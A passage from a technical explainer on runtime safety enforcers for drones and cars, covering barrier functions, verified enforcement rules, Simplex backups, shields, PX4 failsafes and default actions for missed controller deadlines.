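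Simulation is practical for complicated machines, and it adapts easily if the fence moves. But it has to run within every period, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. It also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the machine might leave the safe set between them. With wind, the enforcer has to simulate a set of possible paths instead of one. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, uses reachable sets to decide when a drone should switch to its safe controller and when it can switch back.

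### Control barrier functions

An enforcer that never let V fall would stop the drone from approaching the fence at all. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) mentions the usual remedy of intervening only near the boundary. The drone can then switch abruptly from normal flight to full braking. A control barrier function makes the change gradual by limiting how fast the remaining room can shrink.

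For a drone approaching the fence, let

h = 10d − v².

This is positive when the drone has more room than it needs to stop and zero when it has exactly enough. If a is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, h changes at the rate −2v(5 + a). Full braking, a = −5, keeps h constant, and anything weaker reduces it. The barrier condition allows h to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

−2v(5 + a) ≥ −kh.

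The designers choose the constant k. With k = 1 per second, a drone flying at 5 m/s can hold its speed until it is 7.5 m from the fence. If it were still flying at 5 m/s when it was 5 m away, it would have to brake with at least half its maximum force, and at 2.5 m with all of it. With k = 2 per second, the restriction starts at 5 m. A smaller k makes the flight smoother but restricts the drone earlier.

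The condition keeps the drone safe only if some available acceleration always satisfies it. One does here because h already describes the enforceable set. The obvious choice h = d fails because its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration does not affect directly. Hobbs and colleagues call finding an enforceable set the key challenge of the method, so barrier functions don't remove the need to calculate one for a complicated machine. The condition also has to hold at every instant, so an enforcer that runs every 50 ms needs either an extra margin or a version of the condition for discrete steps.

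Wind can invalidate a barrier function that worked without it. If a gust adds 1 m/s² of acceleration towards the fence, h falls at the rate 2v even under full braking, so no command satisfies the condition when h is zero. The designers must replace h with 8d − v², which assumes that only 4 m/s² of braking remains. With several disturbances, the condition must hold for every combination of them. Hobbs and colleagues show that if these combinations form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, the enforcer only has to check the corners.

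### Proving that the calculated set is correct

All these calculations run on software, and a software error could put a lost state into C. As a precaution, one program can propose the set and another can prove it correct. In *Formal verification of octorotor flight envelope using barrier functions and SMT solving*, Heersink, Sylla and Warren (2021) used barrier functions to propose regions around the states that an eight-rotor drone was commanded to reach. An automatic solver called dReal then proved that the drone could not leave those regions. They also covered rotors stuck at a fixed thrust and proved that the controller never commands more thrust than the rotors can deliver, which Romagnoli and colleagues had assumed.

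Hellwig and colleagues divide the work in the same way for reachability analysis. Reachability tools round their numbers, and nobody has verified their highly optimised code. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, gives exact proofs but cannot handle the large formulas that reachability tools produce. The researchers therefore use an ordinary numerical tool to find the set, a zonotope, and convert its numbers to exact fractions. KeYmaera X proves that a polynomial approximates the machine's motion over one period to within a given error bound.

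The remaining task is to prove that the machine is back in the set at the end of the period and that it stays within its safety limits throughout. It may briefly leave the set between two readings. Each proof requires showing that one zonotope lies inside another. A fast numerical solver searches for a small matrix and vector that demonstrate this, and the theorem prover only has to check them. The conditions include some slack, so rounding in the solver doesn't invalidate the proof. Hellwig and colleagues proved in the prover's logic that the two facts together guarantee safety for any number of periods.

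They tried the method on a point mass and a model of a jet engine, each with only two state variables. For the point mass, they checked the final containment by eye on a plot, noting that their theorem would also give a formal proof. The example allows disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in velocity and 0.1 m/s² in acceleration. But the proved error bounds grow by only about a millionth of a unit per second, so they appear to cover only motion without disturbances, whereas a proof for the fenced drone would have to account for wind.

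## Building the logical enforcer

Once the designers know the enforceable set C and the safe actions in each state, the logical enforcer can be short. Most of the remaining design work is choosing what it sends in place of an unsafe action. A drone about to cross the fence could stop, slow down slightly, or follow a verified autopilot for a while. The choice affects what engineers have to verify and how much of the mission the drone can still carry out.

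### The enforcement rule and its proof

For each state s in C, the designers fix a set μ(s) of permitted actions. Every permitted action must be safe, but the designers may leave out some safe actions to keep the test simple. If the controller proposes action a in state s, the enforcer of de Niz and colleagues sends

a′ = a if a is in μ(s), and a′ = pick(μ(s)) otherwise,

where pick returns any one element of the set.

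Under this rule, a drone that starts in C stays in C. Suppose it is in state s in C at the start of some period. Whichever branch of the rule applies, a′ belongs to μ(s), so it is a safe action and every state in R(s, a′) lies in C. The drone is in one of those states when the next period starts, so by induction it is in C at the start of every period. C contains only safe states, so the drone is inside the fence at every reading.

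The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose a, so the result holds for both a neural network and a person with a joystick. It does require that R include everything the real drone might do, that the state reading be correct, and that an action go out in every period. The set μ(s) must also never be empty. Every state in C has at least one safe action by definition, but designers who leave some safe actions out of μ(s) have to check that at least one remains.

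The geofence rule in the 2018 paper shows how a simplification can go wrong. The drone flies at constant speed, and each action is an angle of flight. When the drone gets too close to a side, the enforcer picks from a set of angles that lead away from that side. Each set spans 150 degrees, so it includes angles that lead almost straight at a neighbouring side. In a corner, the enforcer could turn the drone away from one side and towards another. Under the formula, the enforcer also picks an angle whenever the drone is close to a side, even if the controller is already steering away.

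### One command near the fence

Suppose the drone is 1 m from the eastern fence and far from the other sides, flying at 3 m/s east and 4 m/s north (5 m/s in total). The controller commands the same velocity again. If the drone uses all its braking against the eastward motion, it needs 3²/10 = 0.9 m to stop moving east. Following the command for one more period would take it 15 cm closer to the fence, leaving only 0.85 m, so the enforcer must replace the command.

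A replacement is safe if the drone still has room to stop its eastward motion at the end of the period. Let w be its eastward speed at that point. If the speed changes evenly during the period, the condition is

1 − 0.025(3 + w) ≥ w²/10,

which holds for w up to about 2.92 m/s. Full eastward braking would bring w down to 2.75 m/s, so the enforcer has some choice.

The hover command brakes the drone along its line of flight, so only three fifths of the braking acts against the eastward motion. If the drone kept braking this way, it would stop after 2.5 m, 1.5 m of it eastward, and would cross the fence. The hover command is still a safe action for this one period, because it lowers the eastward speed to 2.85 m/s. In the next period it is no longer safe, and the enforcer has to send a command that brakes harder against the eastward motion. An enforcer that can only substitute the hover command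 needs a smaller enforceable set, with a larger margin at the fence.

The enforcer also has to check the four sides together. If the same drone were 0.9 m from the eastern fence and 1.6 m from the northern one, it could stop before either fence but not before both, because each stop would require its full braking capacity.

### Picking any permitted action

The rule lets the enforcer pick any element of μ(s), and an arbitrary pick needs the least verification. Engineers have to show that the membership test is correct and that the picked action passes it. For the fence, the test takes a few lines of arithmetic.

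The test took much more computation on the Software Engineering Institute's drone. De Niz and colleagues used the Z3 solver there because it let them verify their enforcers and combine several of them. They reduced Z3's unpredictable running time by storing earlier results, and as they tuned this caching, the temporal enforcer intervened less often.

Picking a replacement arbitrarily can also harm the mission. In the example, flying west and hovering are both permitted for the next period, and an enforcer that alternated between them would make the drone lurch. Designers who use this option normally assign one replacement to each situation.

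### The nearest permitted action

A safety filter sends the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. It solves a small optimisation problem in every period:

minimise |a′ − a|² subject to a′ being in μ(s).

In the example, it would lower the eastward speed from 3 to 2.92 m/s and leave the northward speed at 4 m/s. Over the following periods, the drone would lose its eastward speed and continue north along the fence, so a survey could continue. Hobbs and colleagues define runtime assurance by these two aims, safety first and then the smallest possible change. They note that designers can also measure the change differently, for example by adding up the deviation over time.

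A control barrier function often makes the problem easy to solve. For a drone flying straight at the fence, the barrier condition limits acceleration to kh/(2v) − 5, so the filter sends the smaller of this value and the controller's. With several directions and obstacles, each condition is still linear in the acceleration, and the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard problem that a small computer can solve quickly.

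The filter has to account for the motors' limits. If it computes braking of 6 m/s² but the motors can deliver only 5 m/s², the drone carries out an action that nobody has checked. With the limits included, the conditions may have no solution. For such cases, *FastBridge* (2026), a filter for fast quadrotors, has a backup manoeuvre that ends in a hover clear of obstacles. A similar backup can save engineers from verifying the solver, because a simple verified test can check the solver's answer and send the backup action if the answer fails or arrives late.

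Changing the controller's command as little as possible also leaves little room for error. In the earlier example, a drone flies straight at the fence from 2.6 m, and immediate full braking stops it 10 cm short. The nearest permitted action brakes less in the first period, and the drone stops exactly at the fence. If the controller keeps commanding east, the filter holds the drone there indefinitely, so it stays safe but doesn't finish the survey.

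Real quadrotors have run such filters in flight. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the method directly to thrust and torque. Torque changes the drone's rotation, then its tilt, and then its speed and position, so the barrier condition must include four successive rates of change. The filter ran 250 times a second on the drone's own computer. In a netted space with a motion-capture system, the drone flew three times along a straight 5.5 m path with nine cylindrical obstacles on or around it. The filter pushed the drone sideways around the obstacles, and the drone continued towards the goal.

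Limited computing power need not rule out an enforcer, even at high speed. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* describes a geofence filter that ran on a 10 g microcontroller while a person flew the drone at more than 100 km/h. The filter evaluates a backup controller during the flight instead of using an explicit formula for the safe set.

Results outdoors were worse. *“Provably Safe” in the Wild* reports 16 field tests of a quadrotor that estimated its own position from camera images and used a barrier-function controller. The quadrotor failed to maintain safety in four of them. The sample is small, but the failures show that a proof about a model guarantees little once the model's assumptions no longer hold.

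In July 2026, the University of Houston announced a "safety supervisor" of the same type. Fickman's *New Autonomous Monitor Prevents Drone Crashes in Real Time* describes an onboard module from Marzia Cescon's laboratory that monitors a quadrotor's tilt and position. A control barrier function changes the command when the drone is about to get too close to a limit. The work appeared in the ASME *Journal of Dynamic Systems, Measurement, and Control*, according to the trade site DroneXL. Cescon's team deliberately gave the drone reference paths that led out of the safe zone, and the supervisor corrected the command each time. The test stand restricted the drone to a couple of axes. Neither account gives the number of flights or how close the drone came to its limits.

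According to DroneXL, the advance is a proof that the supervisor will catch the drone every time. Like any such guarantee, it holds only for gusts no stronger than the designers assumed.

### Handing over to a backup controller

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, in which a more capable but unverified controller runs the machine and a simple verified controller serves as backup. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to the backup when the machine is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover it. According to de Niz and colleagues, much of the original work concerns where to put this switching boundary.

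Engineers have to verify the backup controller, the region from which it can recover, and the monitor. They also have to predict the worst that any command could do before the next reading, but not what each particular command would do. The monitor therefore needs little computing power, as long as the recovery region has a simple description.

The drawback is that the unverified controller has less room, because the recovery region is specific to one backup controller and is usually smaller than C. If the backup brakes along the line of flight, the drone flying at 3 m/s east and 4 m/s north needs 1.5 m of eastward room instead of 0.9 m. The monitor also takes over completely, so the drone loses its northward speed as well.

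A complete takeover is appropriate for an emergency manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system detected the danger, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the recovery manoeuvre did not depend on the pilot's intentions.

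Returning control to the original controller too soon can cause repeated switching. Suppose the backup stops the drone 25 cm from the fence and immediately returns control. If the original controller still commands east, the drone accelerates to 1 m/s within 0.2 s. The backup then has to brake again, and the drone stops 5 cm from the fence. This switching, often called chattering, wears out the machine and can shake a camera enough to ruin a survey.

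The usual remedy is to put the boundary for handing control back further inside the area than the boundary for taking it away. For example, the backup might fly the drone to a point 5 m from the fence before the controller resumes. This stops the rapid switching, but a controller that keeps heading for the fence will still trigger the backup every few seconds. The backup must also be able to fly the drone back as well as brake, and engineers have to verify both.

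### Shields computed from a specification

A program can also construct the enforcer automatically from a formal specification and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. An enforcer built this way is called a shield, and Könighofer and colleagues describe the standard method for computing one. The specification is usually a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. It can express rules such as "the drone never leaves the fence" and "whenever the first signal rises, the second rises within five steps". For timed rules like the second, the program adds the necessary counters itself.

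The program then solves a safety game. One player chooses the machine's action, and the other, representing the environment, chooses one of that action's possible outcomes. The first player wins if the run never violates the specification. Eliminating the lost states on the small grid solved such a game. The 24 remaining states are those from which the first player can win, and the shield is the list of safe actions in each.

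A post-shield replaces unsafe actions after the controller has chosen them. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the controller's options before it chooses, which suits learned policies that select from a fixed set of actions. A faulty controller could still choose a removed action, so a pre-shield protects the machine only if something also checks the controller's choice.

Engineers have to verify the model and the specification, and either the program that solves the game or the table it produces. During operation, the enforcer only looks up the current state, but the table can be enormous. Dividing the fenced area into 10 cm squares and each of the two speeds into steps of 0.25 m/s gives about a billion states, even without the drone's tilt, and each state needs a list of permitted actions. No algorithm can compute the most permissive enforcer for every continuous system, so designers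 have to simplify the model of the motion or accept a stricter enforcer.

An enforcer can avoid using the table by analysing only the next few steps while the machine is running. Könighofer and colleagues report that their online method has no guaranteed limit on its computation time, so it suits a machine that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a drone flying at 5 m/s.

Other shields, called probabilistic shields, accept some risk and block an action if the estimated probability of staying safe afterwards falls below a threshold. Giacobbe and colleagues used this technique on 31 Atari games with 43 safety properties, and Könighofer and colleagues describe the resulting players as the safest available in 2022. Those shields checked only a limited number of steps ahead, so they could miss lost states, as a one-step check would on the small grid.

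Shields can also operate during training, when a policy tries out random actions. In several of the surveyed experiments, this improved performance when following the safety rule also helped with the task. Nageshrao and colleagues recorded each action the shield changed and replayed the situation to the learner, so that it learned more quickly to avoid unsafe choices.

Researchers now also use the word "shield" for filters on continuous commands. Fan (2026), in *Energy-efficient UAV−UGV coordinated control under line-of-sight maintenance constraint*, trained a policy to fly a drone ahead of a ground vehicle. An online shield adjusts each velocity command so that the drone avoids obstacles and stays visible to the vehicle. In simulations, the drone avoided collisions, kept its line of sight and used less energy.

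For planners based on large language models, Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex-style layer with a monitor, a verified safe controller, and either shielding or switching. The language model would help interpret the scene and draft plans but would not drive the machine directly. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the design. A fence enforcer would work the same way with such a planner as with any other, because it checks only the final velocity command. A rule such as "do not fly over people" is harder to enforce, because the enforcer would need people's locations, which would come from another learned component.

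### Enforcing traffic rules

Cars have to obey rules that are much longer than "stay inside the fence". *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) is an enforcer for Apollo, an open-source driving system, and uses a formal version of Chinese traffic law. It checks the path that Apollo plans to drive by computing the robustness degree, which measures how far the plan is from breaking a rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the planned top speed is 85 km/h, the robustness degree is 5.

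When a plan's robustness falls to a chosen threshold or below, REDriver finds the first point where this happens. It calculates which quantity, such as speed or position, would raise the robustness most for a given change, and alters that one. If the change overshoots and lowers the robustness, REDriver halves it until the robustness rises. In one example, it moves a single planned position 7.7 m back from a junction and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. REDriver has no model of the car's motion, so it doesn't check whether the car can follow the repaired plan.

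Sun and colleagues selected simulated junctions where Apollo was known to break the traffic-light rules. They ran each scenario 100 times with Apollo alone and 100 times with the enforcer at each of 13 thresholds. At the best threshold, the number of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 40 to 99 at one junction and from 18 to 96 at another. At both, the enforcer helped by making the car drive on where Apollo alone had been too cautious and stopped. At a third junction, with heavy traffic, the number rose only from 45 to 55, because Apollo often issued a stop command, which overrides the planned path.

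Too high a threshold also leads to unneeded interventions, in which the controller's own action would have been acceptable. Many good plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so at a threshold of 1.0 REDriver began to repair them too. The share of altered plans at the second junction rose from about 4% to 43%, and the number of successful runs fell from 96 to 35. The overcautious enforcer caused most of the violations that a slightly lower threshold had prevented.

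REDriver's checks took less than 2.5 ms on average and 11.3 ms at most, but these measurements don't establish a worst case. REDriver also has no invariance proof. Sun and colleagues prove that each repair raises the plan's robustness, but the repaired plan can still break the law. They counted a law as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half the runs, a far weaker standard than the one de Niz and colleagues set for the fence.

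### Crashes prevented and distance lost

The costs of enforcement are clearest in a 2025 experiment by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. Their enforcer supervised a neural network that chose once or twice a second whether a car should speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. It made the car brake whenever the gap to the vehicle in front was no greater than

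vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. The vehicle in front travels at speed u and brakes at up to B. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at a for one response time before it brakes. For the fenced drone at 2 m/s, with a stationary fence, the formula gives the same 0.61 m margin as before.

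The team tested an ordinary driving network and an adversarial one trained with rewards for collisions. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, with 50 runs per configuration. Without enforcement, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, 200 of them with the adversarial network. With enforcement, 1 of 800 runs did. In that run, the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead and detected one in its own lane too late. The car was making one decision per second, and no enforced run crashed at two decisions per second.

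The table shows the single-lane results at one decision per second. The "cautious" rule always assumes that the car is at top speed and the vehicle in front is standing still.

| Network | Enforcement | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance (km) | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 0 | 0.97 | – |
| Ordinary | cautious | 0 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Ordinary | normal gap | 0 | 0.89 | 21% |
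| Ordinary | normal gap, speeds up when clear | 0 | 1.44 | 40% |
| Adversarial | none | 50 | 0.08 | – |
| Adversarial | cautious | 0 | 1.34 | 63% |
| Adversarial | normal gap | 0 | 1.47 | 51% |
| Adversarial | normal gap, speeds up when clear | 0 | 1.47 | 51% |

The ordinary network never crashed on a single lane even without interventions, so the interventions there did not reduce crashes. The cautious rule changed the fewest actions but cut the distance travelled by more than 90%. It made the car fall back until no vehicle was in view, and the network then slowed the car to a halt without further intervention. This rule would have ranked best of the three by number of interventions alone, so designers also need to measure how much of the mission the machine completes.

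With the adversarial network, the normal rule changed 51% of the actions in every run. Bombarda and colleagues explain that this network always tries to accelerate, so the car was probably speeding up and braking in alternate seconds. This resembles the repeated switching of a Simplex system, but here it happens because the enforcer has only a few coarse actions available.

Before the runs, the team used a model checker, a program that examines all possible states of a model, to prove that the enforcer commands braking whenever the gap is too small. This doesn't prove that braking at that point prevents a collision, which the invariance proof would require.

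The enforcer ran as a separate program that received each request over a web interface. Its slowest configuration added about 6 seconds to a run of 200 decisions, or 30 ms per decision. This delay is negligible for a car that decides twice a second, but it would take up more than half of the drone's 50 ms period.

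## Choosing the default action for a missed deadline

If the controller misses its deadline, the temporal enforcer sends the same default action whatever the drone's state, whereas the logical enforcer can replace a wrong command with one that suits the drone's position and speed. Using a fixed default keeps the temporal enforcer's code short, and it still works if the software that reads the position has hung along with the controller. However, the default has to be safe in every state the drone might be in, and few actions meet that requirement.

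### The condition and its cost

De Niz and colleagues add the temporal enforcer as one more step after the logical one. If a′ is the checked command and d is the default action, the machine receives

â = d if no a′ has arrived in time, and â = a′ otherwise.

The 2019 paper requires d to be a safe action in every enforceable state, so R(s, d) ⊆ C for every s in C.

Such an action may not exist, because the action that keeps the drone safe can differ from state to state. For example, the drone might again be flying at 3 m/s east and 4 m/s north, but now 0.9 m from the eastern fence. Braking its eastward motion as hard as possible would just stop it in time, so the state is enforceable. But if the drone receives the hover command, one period later it is 0.75 m from the fence and needs 0.81 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid crossing the fence. Hovering is therefore not safe in every state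 of C.

The designers then have to shrink the set until the default action d is safe in every remaining state. Sending d repeatedly will keep the drone in this smaller set. The largest such set therefore consists of the states from which repeating d forever never breaks the requirement. This is the recovery region of a Simplex system whose backup controller can issue only one command.

For hovering, the smaller set is easy to describe. A drone at position (x, y) with total speed v comes to rest at

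(x + v·vx/10, y + v·vy/10).

If that point is inside the rectangle, the straight path to it is too, so the enforcer only has to check one point against four sides. This requires little extra distance from the fence. A drone flying straight at the fence needs 2.5 m with either set. The difference is largest at 30 degrees to the fence, where a drone at full speed needs 1.25 m instead of 0.63 m.

The logical enforcer must also use the smaller set. Otherwise it could pass a command that leaves the drone in a state where hovering would not keep it safe if the next command missed its deadline.

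The enforcer can send the same hover command in every state because the flight controller uses its own measurements to tilt the drone against its motion. The safety argument therefore has to cover the flight controller too. An enforcer connected directly to the motors would have no suitable default action, because no single propeller setting stops a drone from every speed and direction.

### Sending zero or holding the last command

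Control engineers separate two decisions about a missed deadline. The first is whether to kill the late computation or let it continue through the next period and skip the computation due then. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) calls this choice a deadline miss handling strategy. The second decision is what the motors do in the meantime, and the usual options are to hold the previous command or set it to zero.

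If designers don't choose a default action for a missed deadline, the actuator holds the previous command. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains that the old value is still in the buffer when the actuator reads it.

Whether it is better to hold the last command or send zero after a missed deadline depends on the situation. Suppose a drone that receives acceleration commands is hovering in a steady wind that pushes it east at 1 m/s², and the controller cancels this with a command of 1 m/s² west. If the controller stops sending commands, holding the last one keeps the drone in place, while zero lets the wind accelerate it to 1 m/s within a second. Zero is better if there is no wind and the drone has just braked from 5 m/s to a standstill in one second, because holding the braking command for another second would leave it flying backwards at 5 m/s.

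The effect of a zero command also depends on which quantity is being commanded. Zero velocity stops the drone, zero acceleration keeps it moving at its current speed, and zero thrust makes it fall. Designers who copy a rule from a control textbook have to check which quantity their enforcer sends.

Much of this research examines whether a system stays stable, which is a different requirement from staying inside a fence. A stable controller may tolerate scattered misses. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* warns that lengthening the period to avoid rare misses can make normal control worse. For the fence, it matters where the misses happen. Each period in which the drone holds a full-speed velocity command takes it another 25 cm, so holding through two misses adds 50 cm to the required margin. Holding indefinitely is safe only if the last command was to hover.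 Designers can therefore hold the last command briefly, up to a fixed limit, but they need another action to follow it.

Designers also need a rule for handling late commands, which are based on old measurements. In 2018, de Niz and colleagues left this decision to the designers of each application. Their 2019 system discards late commands.

### What an autopilot does when commands stop

The flight controller in the 2019 simulation ran PX4, an open-source autopilot with its own fallbacks. In Offboard mode, PX4 follows commands from another computer. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, that computer must signal twice a second that it is still running. If the signals stop for longer than a user-set timeout, PX4 leaves the mode and lands or takes another action the user has chosen.

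A timeout of half a second or more is much slower to react than a temporal enforcer. The fenced drone's controller sends 20 commands a second, so 18 of every 20 could go missing without triggering the timeout. With a timeout of 1 s, a drone at full speed would fly 5 m on its last command and take another 2.5 m to stop, a total of three times its braking distance.

The connection to the autopilot can also hide a missed deadline. Over MAVLink, a common message format for drones, each command also serves as the signal that the controller is running. Over ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, the command and the signal are separate messages, and PX4 triggers no failsafe if the commands stop while the signal continues. If a controller sends the two from separate threads, its planner could hang and leave the drone flying on an old velocity command. A temporal enforcer avoids this because it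 waits for the checked command itself.

PX4's ordinary geofence does not make up for the delay. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the fence action triggers only after the drone has crossed the fence. The documentation for version 2.0 describes a second, inner fence, which is off by default, and recommends a margin of at least v²/2a for a drone that can hover, where a is the braking rate. For the fenced drone, this is again 2.5 m. The documentation advises adding more for tailwind, position error and the time the drone takes to tilt.

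### Hovering, landing and flying home

Hovering suits the fenced drone because it is quick to command and easy to reverse. If the controller misses one deadline and then recovers, the drone has slowed by at most 0.25 m/s for each period of braking and can continue.

A zero-velocity command sets no target position, so a steady velocity error of 0.1 m/s moves the drone 6 m in a minute. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* describes a Hold mode that keeps the drone at a position against wind. An enforcer that may have to act for more than a few seconds should request a similar position hold.

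Neither works in strong wind. If a drone can fly at 12 m/s through the air and the wind blows at 14 m/s, the drone drifts at 2 m/s even when it flies into the wind at full speed, and from the middle of the field it crosses the nearer fence in 15 s. PX4 can be set to hold, return, land or shut down when the wind exceeds a limit, but by default it does nothing. A drone can't hold its position in wind this strong, so the useful settings are those that bring it down early.

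A drone also needs a position estimate to hold its position. When PX4 loses its estimate in an autonomous mode, it tries to return home, which requires a global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires only a local estimate. As a last resort, it descends with no horizontal control. A drone that descends from 10 m at 1 m/s in a wind that carries it at 3 m/s touches down 30 m away, half the width of the field, so a margin of a few metres is not enough.

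Landing ends the flight and stops the battery drain. It is a bad immediate response to one late command, because every brief delay would start a descent. Its safety also depends on what is below the drone. The fence requirement doesn't cover what is on the ground, so a pond or a group of people inside the rectangle counts as a safe place to land unless the designers exclude it. Switching off the motors is worse, except in an emergency where the drone has a parachute. PX4 can trigger the parachute through its flight termination action, which is disabled by default.

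Flying home depends on more conditions than the other default actions, because the drone needs a position estimate, a clear route and enough charge. PX4 can start the return when the estimated flight time left falls to the time needed to get back, so it starts earlier when the drone is farther away. If PX4 measures the battery itself, it can estimate the flight time left only after the user enters the battery's capacity. Without that value, this return never triggers and PX4 gives no warning. A simple charge threshold still applies, but it doesn't account for distance.

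Some aircraft cannot hover, so they circle instead. PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives fixed-wing aircraft a default minimum airspeed of 10 m/s and a stall speed of 7 m/s. Sending one a velocity of zero would not slow it down, because PX4's fixed-wing controller does not support commands that contain only a velocity.

An aircraft circling in still air at 10 m/s and a 30-degree bank needs a circle about 35 m across, which fits inside the fence. At 15 m/s, PX4's default cruising speed, the circle is about 79 m across, too wide for the 60 m field. The designers would have to slow the aircraft, bank it more steeply or find a larger field.

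Repeating the command to circle can also carry an aircraft farther past the fence. If its circle crosses the fence and the autopilot starts a new circle there, the new one lies farther out. PX4 therefore keeps the original centre when both of its fences are set to hold. A temporal enforcer that sends "circle here" in every period would move the centre 20 times a second, so it has to set the centre only once.

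### When stopping is not safe

Braking, the obvious default action for a car, does little harm after one missed deadline but can cause a rear-end collision if it continues to a full stop. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for 50 ms loses only 0.4 m/s. But suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s brakes to a stop with another car 25 m behind it at the same speed. If the second driver brakes just as hard but starts 1.5 s later, the second car needs a gap of 37.5 m and hits the first.

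If the requirement covers traffic behind as well as ahead, there may be no fixed action that is safe in every state, because braking can be unsafe when a vehicle is close behind and keeping speed can be unsafe when one is close in front. Shrinking the enforceable set helps little, because the car cannot stop others from following too closely. Designers usually have to assume that the driver behind keeps a proper distance, so the guarantee holds only when that driver does.

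A car can also stop in the wrong place, such as on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station exit. If the requirement covers only collisions with the vehicle ahead, these positions count as safe.

Pulling over avoids some of these problems but needs an accurate picture of the surroundings. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. In its recall notice that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and made the taxi pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

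A detected collision, not a missed deadline, triggered the fallback in this accident, and the fallback ran on time and as programmed. The accident is still relevant to choosing a default action because the harm came from the fallback moving the car based on a wrong estimate of its situation. Staying put would have been better there but could be fatal on a railway crossing. No fixed action handles both cases, and an action that adapts to the situation is only as reliable as the perception it depends on.

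### Preparing an escape in advance

A temporal enforcer has little time to work out anything better than its fixed action once the deadline is near, but it does have time beforehand. In the 2019 design, each task has an untrusted part (the guest task) that runs in the ordinary operating system and a trusted part (the hypertask) that runs in the hypervisor and issues the default action. The hypertask is idle while the guest task delivers its commands on time.

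*Toward Precomputation in Real-Time Mixed-Trust Scheduling* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the hypertask's idle turns. The hypertask could check whether any obstacles are nearby, since gentler braking would be enough if there are none, or it could build an escape trajectory over several periods. If the guest task then misses its deadline, the hypertask follows the stored result instead of braking as hard as it can.

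The designers set a minimum number of preparatory runs. If the guest task fails before completing them, for example after 19 of 20, the hypertask ignores the unfinished work and issues the ordinary default action. Safety therefore does not depend on completing the preparation. The fixed action must still satisfy the original condition, so the proposal improves the response without enlarging the set of states in which the drone may fly.

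The paper covers only the timing and reports no experiment. It extends the equations for checking whether every task meets its deadline so that preparatory runs and enforcement runs can take different amounts of time. It assumes that at least one enforcement run follows each full set of preparatory runs, an assumption de Niz and colleagues planned to relax later.

Keeping the trajectory valid is harder. Twenty runs at 50 ms take a second, and the fenced drone can fly 5 m in that time. A path computed from the drone's earlier position may now start in the wrong place or lead through an obstacle that has since moved. The hypertask would have to plan from a predicted position or check the stored path against the current state before using it. Both options add trusted code and require sensor readings that the fixed action did not need. Long preparatory runs also leave the guest task less time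 in each period.

Preparing a fallback path in advance is hardly worth the effort for the fenced drone, because hovering already works almost everywhere. It is more useful for a car on a motorway, which could follow the path to the hard shoulder instead of stopping in a live lane.

### When the controller never recovers

For the quantities in the model, the condition on the default action also covers a controller that never responds, because repeating the action keeps the drone in the enforceable set forever. If the state also includes the battery's charge, and running out in the air counts as unsafe, then hovering indefinitely is unsafe from every state in the air, however full the battery is.

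De Niz and colleagues deliberately crashed the operating system's kernel while two tasks were running, and both hypertasks continued to run in every period. A video from the Software Engineering Institute shows a drone still hovering after its kernel has crashed. Neither demonstration continues to the point where the drone has to come down.

One solution is for the hypertask to count missed periods and change its action after a set number. The drone might hover for the first 600 missed periods (30 s), then fly home and land. The later action has to be safe only in the states that the earlier one can lead to. After hovering, the drone is stationary inside the fence, and because the fence is a rectangle with the base inside it, a straight flight home stays inside it too. The battery reserve has to cover the 30 s of hovering as well as the flight back, which takes about 23 s from the farthest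 corner. If the drone has no verified routine for flying home, landing on the spot is the simpler choice.

For most failures, PX4 first holds for a set delay, which gives a person time to take over, and then returns or lands. If a satellite receiver fails and recovers during that delay, the mission resumes. Once the return or landing has begun, it continues even if the receiver recovers.

The hypervisor could also restart the crashed system while the drone hovers. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2017) list conditions for such a recovery. The restart must finish while the machine's inertia still keeps it safe, and frequent restarts must not destabilise it. Hovering by default extends the time limit from the fraction of a second before the drone reaches the fence to the minutes of charge left in the battery. Hovering does not help if the same input crashes the controller again after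 each restart, so the hypertask also needs a limit on restarts, after which it lands the drone and leaves it on the ground.

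## Setting the timer that triggers the default action

A default action keeps the drone safe only if it is sent in time. The timer that triggers it has to fire early enough for the trusted code to finish within the period, but late enough for the untrusted controller to do its job in normal flight. The time each needs depends on what else the processor has to run.

### Delaying other tasks and being late

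Suppose one processor on the drone runs two tasks. Task 1 sets the horizontal velocity every 50 ms, and task 2 sets the height every 100 ms. Task 1 has priority, so it interrupts task 2 whenever it is ready to run. If task 1 enters an endless loop, task 2 never runs again, and task 1 never sends another command. De Niz and colleagues treated these two failures as separate faults in their 2018 paper because they need different fixes.

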